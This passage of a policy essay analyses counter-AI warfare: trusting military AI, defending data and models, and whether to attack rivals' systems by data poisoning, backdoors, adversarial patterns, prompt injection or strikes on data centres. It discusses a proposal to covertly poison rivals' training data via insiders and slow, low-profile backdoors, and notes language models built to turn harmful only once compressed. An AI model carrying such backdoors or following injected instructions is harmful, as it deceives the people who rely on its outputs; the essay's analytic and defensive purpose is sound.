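Staff can regain confidence in a classifier by checking its results, for example by looking at an image it labeled as a tank. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that past reliability can't show whether to trust a system's plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent. Nobody knows in advance whether these are right, and the outcome may not show it either, because the best available plan can still fail and one based on a meaningless correlation can work. If a system judges that a supply depot is probably in a certain valley and scouts find nothing there, the judgment may still have been sound.

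Strange advice isn't a reliable sign that something is wrong with an AI either. Pfaff discusses Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War, in which Grant ignored accepted principles, left his supply lines behind and won. If an AI recommended a plan this bold, a staff that suspected tampering would find it hard to tell whether an adversary had planted it.

Pfaff proposes judging a system by its "fit", meaning how well the people, software and data together make the battlefield intelligible, support plausible hypotheses and improve decisions through feedback. This seems useful for designing a system, but it is less useful for deciding whether someone has tampered with one, because a skilful deception would also look intelligible and plausible.

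The argument is stronger for plans than for forecasts. Staff can check numerical forecasts against outcomes, since about 70 of every 100 events rated 70% likely should happen. But this takes many cases. Even for simple right-or-wrong answers, staff would need to check about 250 outputs before a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85.5% stood out from chance. A classifier may produce that many in an hour, while a headquarters may draft only a handful of major plans in a campaign. Doubt about planning software would therefore probably last longer than doubt about a classifier.

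### Chinese experts' doubts

Some armed forces already doubt their own AI, and an adversary could build on those doubts. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI in warfare and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59.

Many of the 59 articles express a lack of trust in the technology. Some authors feared that commanders would not trust recommendations nobody could explain, and others feared that adversarial examples would deceive neural networks. Several worried about data, because China has not fought a war in more than four decades, its exercises lack the intensity of combat, and some of its military records are still on paper. Even data from a real battle might be hard to label because of enemy deception.

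An adversary could exploit these experts' fear of intrusion in particular. The experts argue that AI is even harder to trust when a military cannot tell whether an enemy has entered its networks. Some also warn that an enemy could contaminate training data or tamper with algorithms.

These articles are weak evidence about what PLA commanders think. Bresnick notes that many authors may not know the true state of Chinese systems and that censorship may have distorted the sample. Bresnick also counted recommendations for improvement as signs that an author saw a weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. The articles predate today's models, and US officials share many of the same worries. Most of the authors still wanted China to develop military AI.

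### Hidden attacks, visible attacks and bluffs

An attack that corrupts outputs works best if nobody notices it, because staff who notice will check more carefully, retrain the model or switch it off. An attack meant to spread doubt works only once somebody notices an error, so achieving one of these aims tends to undermine the other.

In the commander's example, a hidden attack makes the enemy lose 4.5 points of accuracy a day, or 180 points if it would stay hidden for another 40 days. Exposing the attack makes the enemy lose 20 points for each day that the system is off, so exposure does more damage if the system stays off for more than nine days. But exposure also shows the enemy what to repair, so the attacker can probably do this only once per flaw.

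The attacker can still do one after the other. According to the Iran Times, the Americans ordered Stuxnet to destroy about 1,000 centrifuges only when it had spread to other computers and was about to be exposed. Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* reports that the president decided to accelerate the attacks even after part of the programme became public in 2010. In Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, Langner argues that exposure ended the operation but not necessarily its usefulness, because it showed the world what such weapons could do.

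Before its exposure, Stuxnet partly avoided the conflict because the operators could notice the failures without realizing they were under attack. The attackers had to limit the damage, since sudden, widespread destruction would have made the operators look for a saboteur.

An adversary could bluff, without any access to the enemy's system, by announcing or leaking that it had poisoned the enemy's training data. The enemy would struggle to disprove this, since no one can search a large model for every possible backdoor. The Chinese experts' fear of undetected intrusion suggests that some officers would take such a claim seriously, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

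A careful commander has good reason to doubt an adversary's claim to have corrupted the commander's AI. An adversary that was still corrupting the system would usually lose by saying so, so the announcement is evidence that it isn't, or that its access has ended. If the commander has seen no planted errors, abandoning the system for good makes sense only if there is more than a 37% chance that the adversary has corrupted 60% of cases. A claim alone should rarely be that convincing, though staging one error at the same time would help. But even a weak claim might justify pausing the system for a few days to check it, and that may be all the adversary needs if it makes the claim just before an offensive.

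## Protecting data, models and human judgment

When an enemy claims to have poisoned an army's training data, the army can check the claim much faster if it has recorded where each image came from and who has changed it. These records are part of a defence that covers a system's whole life. Each step in that defence protects one or more of the three dependencies (data, predictability and trust) and sacrifices some speed or accuracy.

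| Step | What it protects | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record where data came from | Data | Slower collection, fewer usable examples |
| Control who can change data and models | Data | Slower sharing and updating |
| Test with an active opponent | Data, predictability | Delay before each release |
| Monitor the system in use | Data, trust | Staff time, false alarms |
| Fall back to another method | Trust | Fewer and less accurate decisions |
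| Recover | Data, trust | Time without the system, or with an older version |

### Recording and controlling data

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives detailed advice on the first two steps. It says developers should compute a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision digitally, and the system should add it to a permanent ledger instead of overwriting the original. The software should check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, the developers should stop and audit the whole database.

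Hashes also block a cheap attack on public datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of web links, some of which point to expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace the images on it. The NSA guidance puts the price of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and $60 in some. A developer can catch the replacements by comparing each download's hash with the one recorded when the curator made the list.

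But a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed a file since it was signed. A corrupt labeller can sign a false label, and an outdated entry like the one for the school in Minab would still pass the check. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) describes an attack in which all the data are genuine. An enemy paints red stars on those of its armoured vehicles that it expects others to photograph, then leaves the stars off in wartime. A classifier that has learned to look for stars misses the vehicles, and the enemy can make it flag civilian vehicles by painting stars on them.

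People therefore still have to look at the images. At 10 seconds each, checking all 4 million would take about 11,000 hours, while checking a random 1% would take 111. If 250 of the images were poisoned, that sample would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of including at least one. If reviewers recognised only a fifth of the poisoned images they saw, their chance of catching at least one would be 39%. Sampling is a quick way to find crude false labels, but it is likely to miss subtle ones and wouldn't reveal the red stars at all.

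The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This advice now looks wrong for backdoors, because extra clean data did almost nothing to stop one in the experiments that came out five months later.

Access rules should separate permission to read data from permission to change it. In the Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered much wider access to data. An office that refuses a data request from the department's AI chief has to justify the refusal within seven days. Wider permission to read gives a spy more material for building a substitute model, though it doesn't let anyone poison the data.

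Language models make this separation harder, because they may follow instructions hidden in the text they read. This is called prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey and classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, concludes that no current defence fully prevents it. The report suggests designing systems to assume it will happen, for example by using several models with different permissions. In a headquarters, the model that summarises intercepted messages would then be unable to edit the target list. However, this adds another handover of the kind that software like Maven was supposed to remove.

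### What GARD and SABER have produced

A red team tests a system by acting as the enemy. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes relevant to this kind of testing. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack, because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying physical patches, and sample defences. Researchers can use Armory to try a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds.

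In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), a DARPA official called GARD's defences state of the art and said the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

GARD's tools are useful, but they aren't evidence that any system in service can resist an attack. A year later, Vassilev and colleagues still found that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee. Few researchers try hard to break their own defences, and differing assumptions make results difficult to compare. Building a filter that recognises adversarial examples is, in theory, as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

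The survey also gives a reason to test the exact version of a model that will go into service. To run a model on a small device such as a drone, developers often store each of its internal numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, which can make the model easier to attack. Researchers have built language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful once the user compresses them, so a test of the full-precision model would miss the harmful behavior.

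DARPA's newer programme, SABER, is meant to build a red team for AI already on or near the battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. The programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", even though the agency had just finished GARD.

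SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the two-year plan for DARPA's SABER programme, which has four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, nine months against drones, and a final period to write up the lessons. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants the red team to attack sensors, data links and the surroundings as well as the model. The ground vehicles carry cameras and laser scanners, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells bidders that the red team must consider several sensors.

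So far, the public record of SABER consists mainly of plans and contracts. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA doesn't seem to have published any results, and full results are unlikely before 2028. Even then, tests on vehicles and drones will reveal little about whether an enemy can mislead Maven or the people who use it.

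### US rules on testing and speed

Congress and the Pentagon's leaders have given the department instructions that are hard to reconcile. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 orders a department-wide security policy that covers model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, and sets standards for testing and monitoring (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Section 1533 requires a standard way to assess AI models, and Section 1513 calls for security requirements for contractors against threats such as data poisoning and insiders, which the department has to weigh against how much they would slow AI down.

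| Requirement | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Security policy for AI | Mid-June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on current security practices | 31 August 2026 |
| Standard assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Assessment of all major AI systems in use | 1 January 2028 |

A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so Maven, with more than 100,000, qualifies. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer than 500 users and so escape the mandatory assessment. Congress also set no minimum standard of performance.

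Hegseth's strategy, issued three weeks after the act, lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release and treats "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The board can't waive the assessments in section 1533, but the department could satisfy the law with an undemanding test. Lawfare likewise warns that the framework might put less emphasis on safety than its text suggests, though it sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

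Updating models often has some defensive value. A pattern computed to fool one model may work less well on its replacement, and the department can correct known errors sooner. But each new model brings unknown faults. If a supplier releases a model every two months and a thorough red-team test takes three, a newer model will be out before each test is finished. A short test before release and a longer one afterwards would be a reasonable compromise, provided someone has the authority to withdraw a model that fails the longer test.

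The conflict may continue into next year's law, because the House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 contains both a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Monitoring, falling back and recovering

Under the NSA guidance's rule of thumb for monitoring, a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to come from distribution shift, and an abrupt one from an attack. This is a sensible first guess in an office, but it is less reliable in war. Smoke, new camouflage and unfamiliar terrain can change the data suddenly, a patient attacker can poison the data gradually, and a backdoor doesn't affect performance until its trigger appears.

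Monitoring software can itself be a target. The US Army wants AI agents that watch its networks and respond to intruders automatically. But an official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) warned that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before.

If monitoring shows a serious problem, the staff need another way to work. Suppose 20 people use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Without it, if each decision takes one person ten minutes, they could make 120. A useful fallback plan therefore specifies which 120 decisions matter most and who can be called in to help. The plan fails if the staff have never practised it, or if the backup method uses the same corrupted database.

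Hegseth's strategy may discourage that practice. It orders a funding review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, which could count against an exercise run entirely by hand. A commander could avoid this by starting an exercise with the system on and cutting it off halfway through, which is also closer to what an enemy would do. No one seems to have published measurements of how well a staff used to Maven performs after losing it.

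Recovery depends on the records from the first step. Suppose investigators find false labels from one of 100 labellers, each of whom handled 40,000 of the 4 million images. If a ledger shows who labelled each image, they can check that person's work in 111 hours instead of spending about 11,000 hours checking every image. They then have to retrain the model on clean data and trace any other models that developers built from the compromised one. They can use an older version in the meantime, but it may contain the same backdoor, and the enemy may already know its errors.

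### Practising when to overrule the software

In April 2025, the newspaper PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on AI. According to Defense One, it proposed adding deception to simulations and running war games in which officers practise spotting and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary added that instructors should see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why. Recent Chinese guidance also covers how units collect, label and track data, and these rules feed into training scenarios and performance scores. These sources show what PLA writers recommend and, in part, what units do, but no published results show whether officers' judgment improves.

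Such training could also teach officers to overrule too much. Suppose half the advice in a drill is wrong. An officer rejects 80% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, then decides alone and is right 70% of the time. The officer gets 75% of the drill's decisions right, compared with 50% for someone who accepts everything. In operations, where perhaps only 5% of the advice is wrong, an officer who rejects advice at the same rates gets 92% right, compared with 95% for someone who accepts everything. With these numbers, the officer does better than someone who accepts everything only if more than about 10% of the advice is wrong.

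Drills therefore need plenty of correct advice, and instructors should count how often officers reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. Instructors should also vary the share of bad advice, so that officers learn to notice when an attack has begun. Defense One recommends that US forces give the units that play the enemy their own AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and put real and fake targets in every major exercise. This would test the software and its users together, which a laboratory can't do. However, these additions take up exercise time, and a unit that sees the same decoys every year may learn to recognize only those decoys.

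U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) sets a more basic requirement, giving the department a year to add AI to the cybersecurity training for military and civilian staff. That may help people recognise a threat such as prompt injection, but it does not replace practice in rejecting a plausible target under time pressure.

### Measuring readiness

Armed forces commonly rate new equipment on a technology readiness scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operations). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A classifier could reach level 7 through a successful demonstration in the desert and still fail in the jungle. The paper proposes five extra tests for an AI system: whether it follows its commanders' aims and limits, whether trials justify confidence in it, whether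 someone oversees it throughout its life, whether its data suit the mission, and whether its users are prepared.

Testing an AI system enough to be confident in it could be expensive. To be 95% sure that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. Browne and Bailey accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions. But these figures hold only if the trials resemble the cases the system will meet. An enemy looks for the rare cases that fail, so a system that has passed 3,000 random trials could still fail every time against one well-chosen decoy.

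The proposal is a sound checklist, but it sets no threshold for most of its five tests. It also rates systems more than units. A brigade's readiness depends on how quickly it notices corrupted outputs, how well it works without the system and how long it takes to restore the system. An exercise could measure all three. The Department of War strategy instead calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and ties future funding mainly to usage and effect. Usage is the easiest of these to measure, but a unit that accepts every output, including corrupted ones, will score well on it.

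### Secrecy and outside testing

Keeping a model secret makes it harder to attack but also harder for outsiders to test. GARD's manager argued for openness by pointing to cryptography, according to MeriTalk, where methods improve because anyone can try to break them. The comparison holds only in part, because the security of a published encryption method rests on a secret key that users can easily change, and a classifier has no such key. Its weaknesses are spread through its parameters, and Georgetown researchers quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine note that developers often can't patch them as they would ordinary software. The case for openness is therefore stronger for methods of attack and defence, which GARD published, than for military models.

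Keeping a model secret may also protect it less than armed forces assume. In RAND's experiment with small photographs, attackers who knew nothing about the network did almost as much damage as those who had a copy of it. Secrecy could matter more for painted patterns in the field, which are harder to get right. SABER should help show how much secrecy matters, because DARPA plans to give the red team different amounts of information about each system.

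Until then, it is probably best to give a few cleared testers full access and keep the model from everyone else, but a small group will miss problems that a large one would find. Starck and colleagues also suggest limiting who can see a system's outputs. This makes the system harder to copy, though some missions may require it to answer many queries or give detailed scores.

### When a second model adds protection

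The NSA guidance recommends combining several distinct models, on the reasoning that an attack may affect only some of them. How much this helps depends on how often they fail together. Suppose each model misses 10% of launchers for reasons of its own, and an enemy hides a fraction *g* of its launchers in a way that fools every model. If any one model can raise an alert, then

share of launchers missed by all *n* models = *g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.1ⁿ.

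| Launchers hidden from every model | One model | Two models | Three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 28% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

When the enemy has hidden 20% of its launchers from every model, adding a third model hardly helps. Adding a radio receiver that detects only half the launchers, but regardless of their paint, would cut the share missed by two models from 20.8% to 10.4%. In this case, a mediocre sensor helps more than another excellent model because its weaknesses are different. The extra detector also adds false alarms. With 10,000 vehicles and a false-alarm rate of 1% for each detector, two independent detectors would produce nearly 200 false alarms, compared with 100 for one.

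Merging data from several sensors in one model doesn't guarantee this benefit. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack on a single type of input can mislead a model that combines several. An attacker can also target several types at once, as with the clothing that fooled both visible and thermal cameras. Adversarial training may become impractical as the number of possible combinations of inputs grows. Separate detectors keep one bad input from corrupting the rest, but they don't help if developers trained all of them on the same poisoned images.

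Peacetime tests can also make models look more independent than they are. Two classifiers may make different mistakes on ordinary pictures but still both fail on a pattern that an enemy designed to fool them both. A red team has to attack all the models together to find out how much protection a second model adds.

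## What a counter-AI campaign needs and when it pays

An enemy who wants one pattern to fool two classifiers has to learn something about both. Attacks on AI take intelligence, preparation and time, and a state that can spare these has to judge whether such attacks would achieve more than ordinary jammers and missiles.

### The strategies on offer

China has the most developed published doctrine for countering military AI. PLA writers had already named data, algorithms and computing power as the strengths China's own military AI would need, and in May 2025 PLA Daily applied the same list to the enemy's AI. According to Defense One, the newspaper recommended attacking all three together as the surest way to defeat the system. An attacker can target the data with decoys, false signatures and poisoned examples, and the computing power with strikes on data centres and floods of electronic noise.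 To target the algorithms, an attacker can craft inputs that, for instance, disturb the "reward" signals a system has learned to pursue or send it on fruitless searches.

Attacking all three guards against the failure of any one attack. If each attack has an independent 30% chance of working and one success is enough, the campaign's chance of success is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But each attack needs different access and different specialists. PLA writers also don't seem to have settled their terms. The newspaper uses "soft kill" to mean swamping computers with noise, whereas a 2024 study by PLA researchers uses it for data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks.

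The PLA also has more to lose from such attacks than it used to. Probasco and colleagues found that it was seeking AI for every domain of warfare. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* describes a PLA Daily commentary that called the Iran war the first to use AI through the whole cycle of operations and urged the PLA to move faster. A January 2026 People's Daily article, summarised by Chinascope, recommends defending against AI-driven electronic warfare with frequency hopping, redundant links and mobile monitoring stations.

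American calls for a similar doctrine are more improvised. In March 2025 Chuck de Caro, a former Pentagon researcher on information warfare, set out four "AI counter measures" on the defence news site C4ISRNET. He would pollute the text that language models learn from, look for flaws that reflect how the PLA organises its programmers, exploit the biases of China's leaders, and burn out computer chips with microwave weapons. His inspiration is chaff, the foil strips that Britain dropped in the Second World War to fill German radars with false echoes. He suggests creating similar clutter in a language model by giving secret weapons names that already appear all over the web for other reasons.

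The analogy is weak because foil of the right length reflects any radar on the matching wavelength, so the British could test it on their own sets, but no such rule shows what a given piece of text will do to somebody else's model. De Caro's own example also counts against his argument. He notes that searching for "Tonopah" and "Goatsucker" brings up the F-117 stealth fighter, so the odd name helps a searcher find the aircraft. A very common name might defeat a keyword search, but a language model also uses the surrounding words.

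The Forge's essay on Australian strategy groups national approaches to military AI into schools. "Defensive resilience", which it attributes to the United States and Britain, treats AI as critical infrastructure, protects it in layers and shares intelligence with allies. "Offensive dominance", which it attributes to China and Russia, involves poisoning data, stealing models and sabotaging algorithms before the enemy can deploy them. A hybrid school, which it attributes to Israel and Singapore, combines strong defences with selected attacks in a crisis. The essay recommends the hybrid for Australia because it considers pure defence a digital Maginot Line and warns that pure offence could escalate out of control.

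These labels fit policies better than countries. The United States helped to build Stuxnet, and the competition to degrade and defeat enemy analytics is already under way, according to an article from NDU Press (2026), the US National Defense University's publisher. The PLA trains officers to reject bad advice from their own software. Most large armed forces will probably adopt some hybrid, and they will still have to decide which attacks are worth funding.

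### Whether a middle power can gain

The Australian essay mainly argues that a middle power can gain by disrupting AI it cannot match, but it exaggerates the spending gap. It says the United States spent about $875 billion on AI in 2022 and China $242 billion, but its own table gives $242 billion as China's entire defence budget. The same table puts pledged annual spending on military AI research at $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion for China and $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion for the United States. Australia's technology fund of $0.5 billion over ten years comes to $50 million a year, so the United States spends 16 to 50 times as much.

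Australia still can't close a gap of that size, and counter-AI doesn't obviously avoid the problem. The essay concedes that a hybrid strategy needs the same resources as developing AI and probably as much time. It offers data deserts and absurd actions as stopgaps, but both are much weaker than it suggests. It also claims that AI becomes more vulnerable as it becomes more sophisticated, but in the Go experiments random moves worked best against a partly trained program.

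A more modest version of the claim holds up, because an army can use decoys and concealment without matching the enemy's AI. In Taiwan's navy journal, 張's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* warns that new PLA software can fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture, which could expose the forces Taiwan hopes to preserve by hiding them. He recommends data pollution and tactical deception, while Taiwan also builds its own AI tools. Deception is the sensible place for a smaller power to start, because it needs no access to the enemy's networks and still has some value if the enemy's AI turns out to matter less than expected.

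### The proposal to poison rivals' data

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rivals' military AI, in peacetime if necessary. An enemy drone might then misclassify American vehicles. This is the boldest American proposal, and it needs a great deal of access. The president would also have to authorise the operation, and Congress would have to be told.

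Conti thinks a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme would offer the best chance of success, although this is also the hardest and riskiest route. Contractors, university laboratories and shared data repositories are other ways in. He suggests avoiding detection by planting a backdoor or adding small distortions over a long period.

He describes poisoning as low-cost, which is true of making the bad examples, but getting them into a military dataset could be very expensive. His evidence on access is also weak. He points out that more than 90% of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after they graduate, but the ones who stay aren't working in Chinese military laboratories.

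The attacker would need to know which model the enemy will field, how often its developers update it, where the training examples come from, and who labels and filters them. It would also need to know what the enemy does with the output, since hiding a truck from a classifier achieves little if a radar operator finds it anyway. The plan works only if the poison gets into the training set and survives until the war, the trigger reaches the sensor, and the wrong output changes a decision. If the attacker is 70% sure of each of these four steps, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

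Survival may be the worst of these problems in peacetime. Let *r* be the chance each month that retraining or discovery removes the flaw, and *w* the chance that war begins. The probability that war comes first is

*w* / (*w* + *r* − *wr*).

With *w* at 0.4% a month, or about 5% a year, and *r* at 10%, this is about 4%. If the enemy rarely retrains and *r* is only 1%, the figure rises to 29%. Conti doesn't estimate how long access would last, and the experiments on language models don't settle it. An agency could keep renewing the poison, but it would risk getting caught each time.

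### How an attacker could tell that it had worked

Conti writes that poisoning can't ensure misidentification and may only make it statistically more likely. That is a realistic aim, but it makes success very hard to observe.

An army could test a trigger by painting it on half its trucks, chosen at random, and counting how many the enemy attacks. If the enemy normally attacks 30% of trucks and the trigger halves this to 15%, the army needs about 120 trucks in each group for an 80% chance of telling the difference from luck. If the trigger only reduces the rate to 27%, the army needs about 3,500 in each group. Few armies could run an experiment that large, and the trucks would have to face similar dangers for the result to mean anything.

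Intercepted messages or a source in the enemy's headquarters would be quicker, but an attacker with such sources may have better uses for them. The attacker learns little when the enemy doesn't fire at a truck. The enemy might have missed it because of the trigger or cloud, or seen it and saved the missile. Conti also expects that a rival might keep using a degraded system because it still destroys things.

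A counter-AI campaign could also provoke retaliation. Conti thinks the United States is particularly exposed because its military and defence-related AI relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If so, its rivals might gain more than it would if both sides poisoned each other's data, and the United States would have an interest in securing its own data before starting such a campaign.

### What the Atlantic Council's experts expect

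*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) covers a wider set of attacks. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out the study with the NATO chief scientist's office. They drew assumptions from published documents and expert interviews, tested them at a closed workshop in Washington, and used the results to write scenarios. The study's conclusions are therefore informed opinion about the next decade, not measurements of how often attacks succeed.

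The study rates people as the most vulnerable component of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power last. The human weaknesses it cites are susceptibility to phishing and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), cognitive bias and loss of skill. Phishing works against any organisation with computers, so the ranking partly reflects security problems that aren't specific to AI. The research on over-reliance supports the rest, though it also suggests training makes a large difference.

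The experts named four attacks as the most likely:

- blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms
- spreading misinformation that doesn't fit any pattern the algorithms know
- cutting undersea cables
- spying on suppliers' private laboratories.

None of these is aimed mainly at the people who use the system, and cutting cables targets infrastructure that the ranking puts among the safer parts. An enemy may still choose an attack because it has the ships or spies to carry it out, even when another part of the system is weaker.

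Kunertova concludes that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. Tangredi (2021) had made the related argument in *Sun Tzu Versus AI* that the contest between information and deception in war has not fundamentally changed. Kunertova's conclusion seems right for sensors, cables and human error, but it is less convincing for the models themselves, whose flaws are harder to patch than those of ordinary software and can enter without anyone breaking into a computer.

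The more important reply, which Kunertova accepts, is that scale and dependence change the consequences. At the US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, an attack that corrupts 1% of recommendations produces ten bad ones an hour. A staff working by hand at 120 decisions an hour would face about one. The flaw also reaches every headquarters that runs the same model, and a force that has forgotten how to work without it can't easily switch it off. Counter-AI should therefore be most worthwhile against opponents who rely heavily on AI, which for now describes the United States better than China.

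### Striking the computers instead

The war with Iran has tested the physical alternative. On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports AWS's statement that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which described this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region went offline, and banking, payment and delivery services failed across the Gulf.

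The US military uses AWS. When a service member consults Claude, the computing usually happens in a secure AWS cloud, far from the service member's ship or aircraft, according to Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected US military computing. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* says the military has not disclosed whether they did, and links AWS to the unclassified version of Claude. There is no public evidence that the secure cloud depended on the Gulf sites.

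The pace of the bombing doesn't suggest that Iran's strikes on data centres caused much disruption. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts more than 4,000 targets hit by the US and Israel in the first four days, and three of those days fell on or after the date of Iran's strikes. It also says that the pace seemed to continue, but the Pentagon's later figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days makes this doubtful. If both figures count the same things, the average after the first four days was about 265 a day. A force that hits the obvious targets first would be expected to slow down like this, so the slowdown isn't evidence either way about the effect of the data-centre strikes. If Iran meant those strikes as a probe, it probably learned little from them.

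Because the strikes caused physical destruction, their effects lasted far longer than those of most jamming could. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and AWS had given up on recovering data held only in one of the UAE zones. Yet most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data. In July, Iran said it had destroyed the core of the Bahrain site in another attack, but AWS had not confirmed this when w.media published *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

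In April, strikes also hit Iran's Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where state media said the information technology centre was a target, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the damaged data centre supported Iran's AI platform. It is not known whether the strikes impaired any Iranian military system.

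A strike can destroy a data centre without stopping its work if other centres have spare capacity. If five equal data centres each run at 80% of capacity and one is destroyed, the other four have just enough room to take over its work. After a second loss, a quarter of the total work has to wait. Poisoning the data used to train a model damages every copy of it, while destroying a data centre removes only one. But a strike might work much better against a country with only one or two suitable sites, or against a headquarters with a single link to the cloud.

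Such strikes can also be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to AI. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* lists damaging the reputations of Gulf states, imposing economic costs and depleting scarce air defence missiles among Iran's likely aims.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares attacks on data, predictability and trust with the main physical and electronic alternatives.

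| Attack | Access needed | Cost to attacker | How long it lasts | How the victim can reverse it | Ease of confirming effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data: poisoning | A route into the training set | $60 to $1,000 for some public datasets; much more for an insider | Until clean retraining, perhaps longer | Find the bad examples and retrain | Very hard |
| Data: decoys and concealment | None | Under $10,000 for a drone decoy | Until the enemy recognises the design | Retrain or add a different sensor | Fairly easy when the enemy fires at decoys |
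| Predictability: computed patterns | The model or a good substitute | Cheap to print, costly to develop | Until the enemy retrains or changes sensors | Retrain on examples | Hard, since a missed target has many causes |
| Predictability: forecasting advice | A similar model or long observation | Mostly analysts' time | Until the model or its instructions change | Choose at random between good options | Moderate, by checking forecasts |
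| Trust: provoking doubt | None for a bluff, some for planted errors | Low for a bluff | Unknown; perhaps days | Test the system and resume | Hard |
| Jamming links | A transmitter in range and knowledge of the signals | Moderate | While the jammer transmits | Wait, switch frequency or work without the link | Often easy |
| Striking sensors | A weapon that can reach them | Low for a small drone, very high for a satellite | Until replacement | Replace them or use others | Damage easy, effect on decisions harder |
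| Striking data centres or power | A location and a weapon in range | A few drones or missiles | More than six months in the Gulf | Move the work elsewhere | Damage easy, military effect hard |

The entries for how long poisoning and doubt last are the least certain, because the evidence comes from small language models and online volunteers. Decoys look like the best value for most armies. They need no access, they cost little, and an army can tell they are working when the enemy wastes shots on them. Poisoning could do more damage than anything else in the table, but the attacker would have to plan a battle without knowing whether it had worked.

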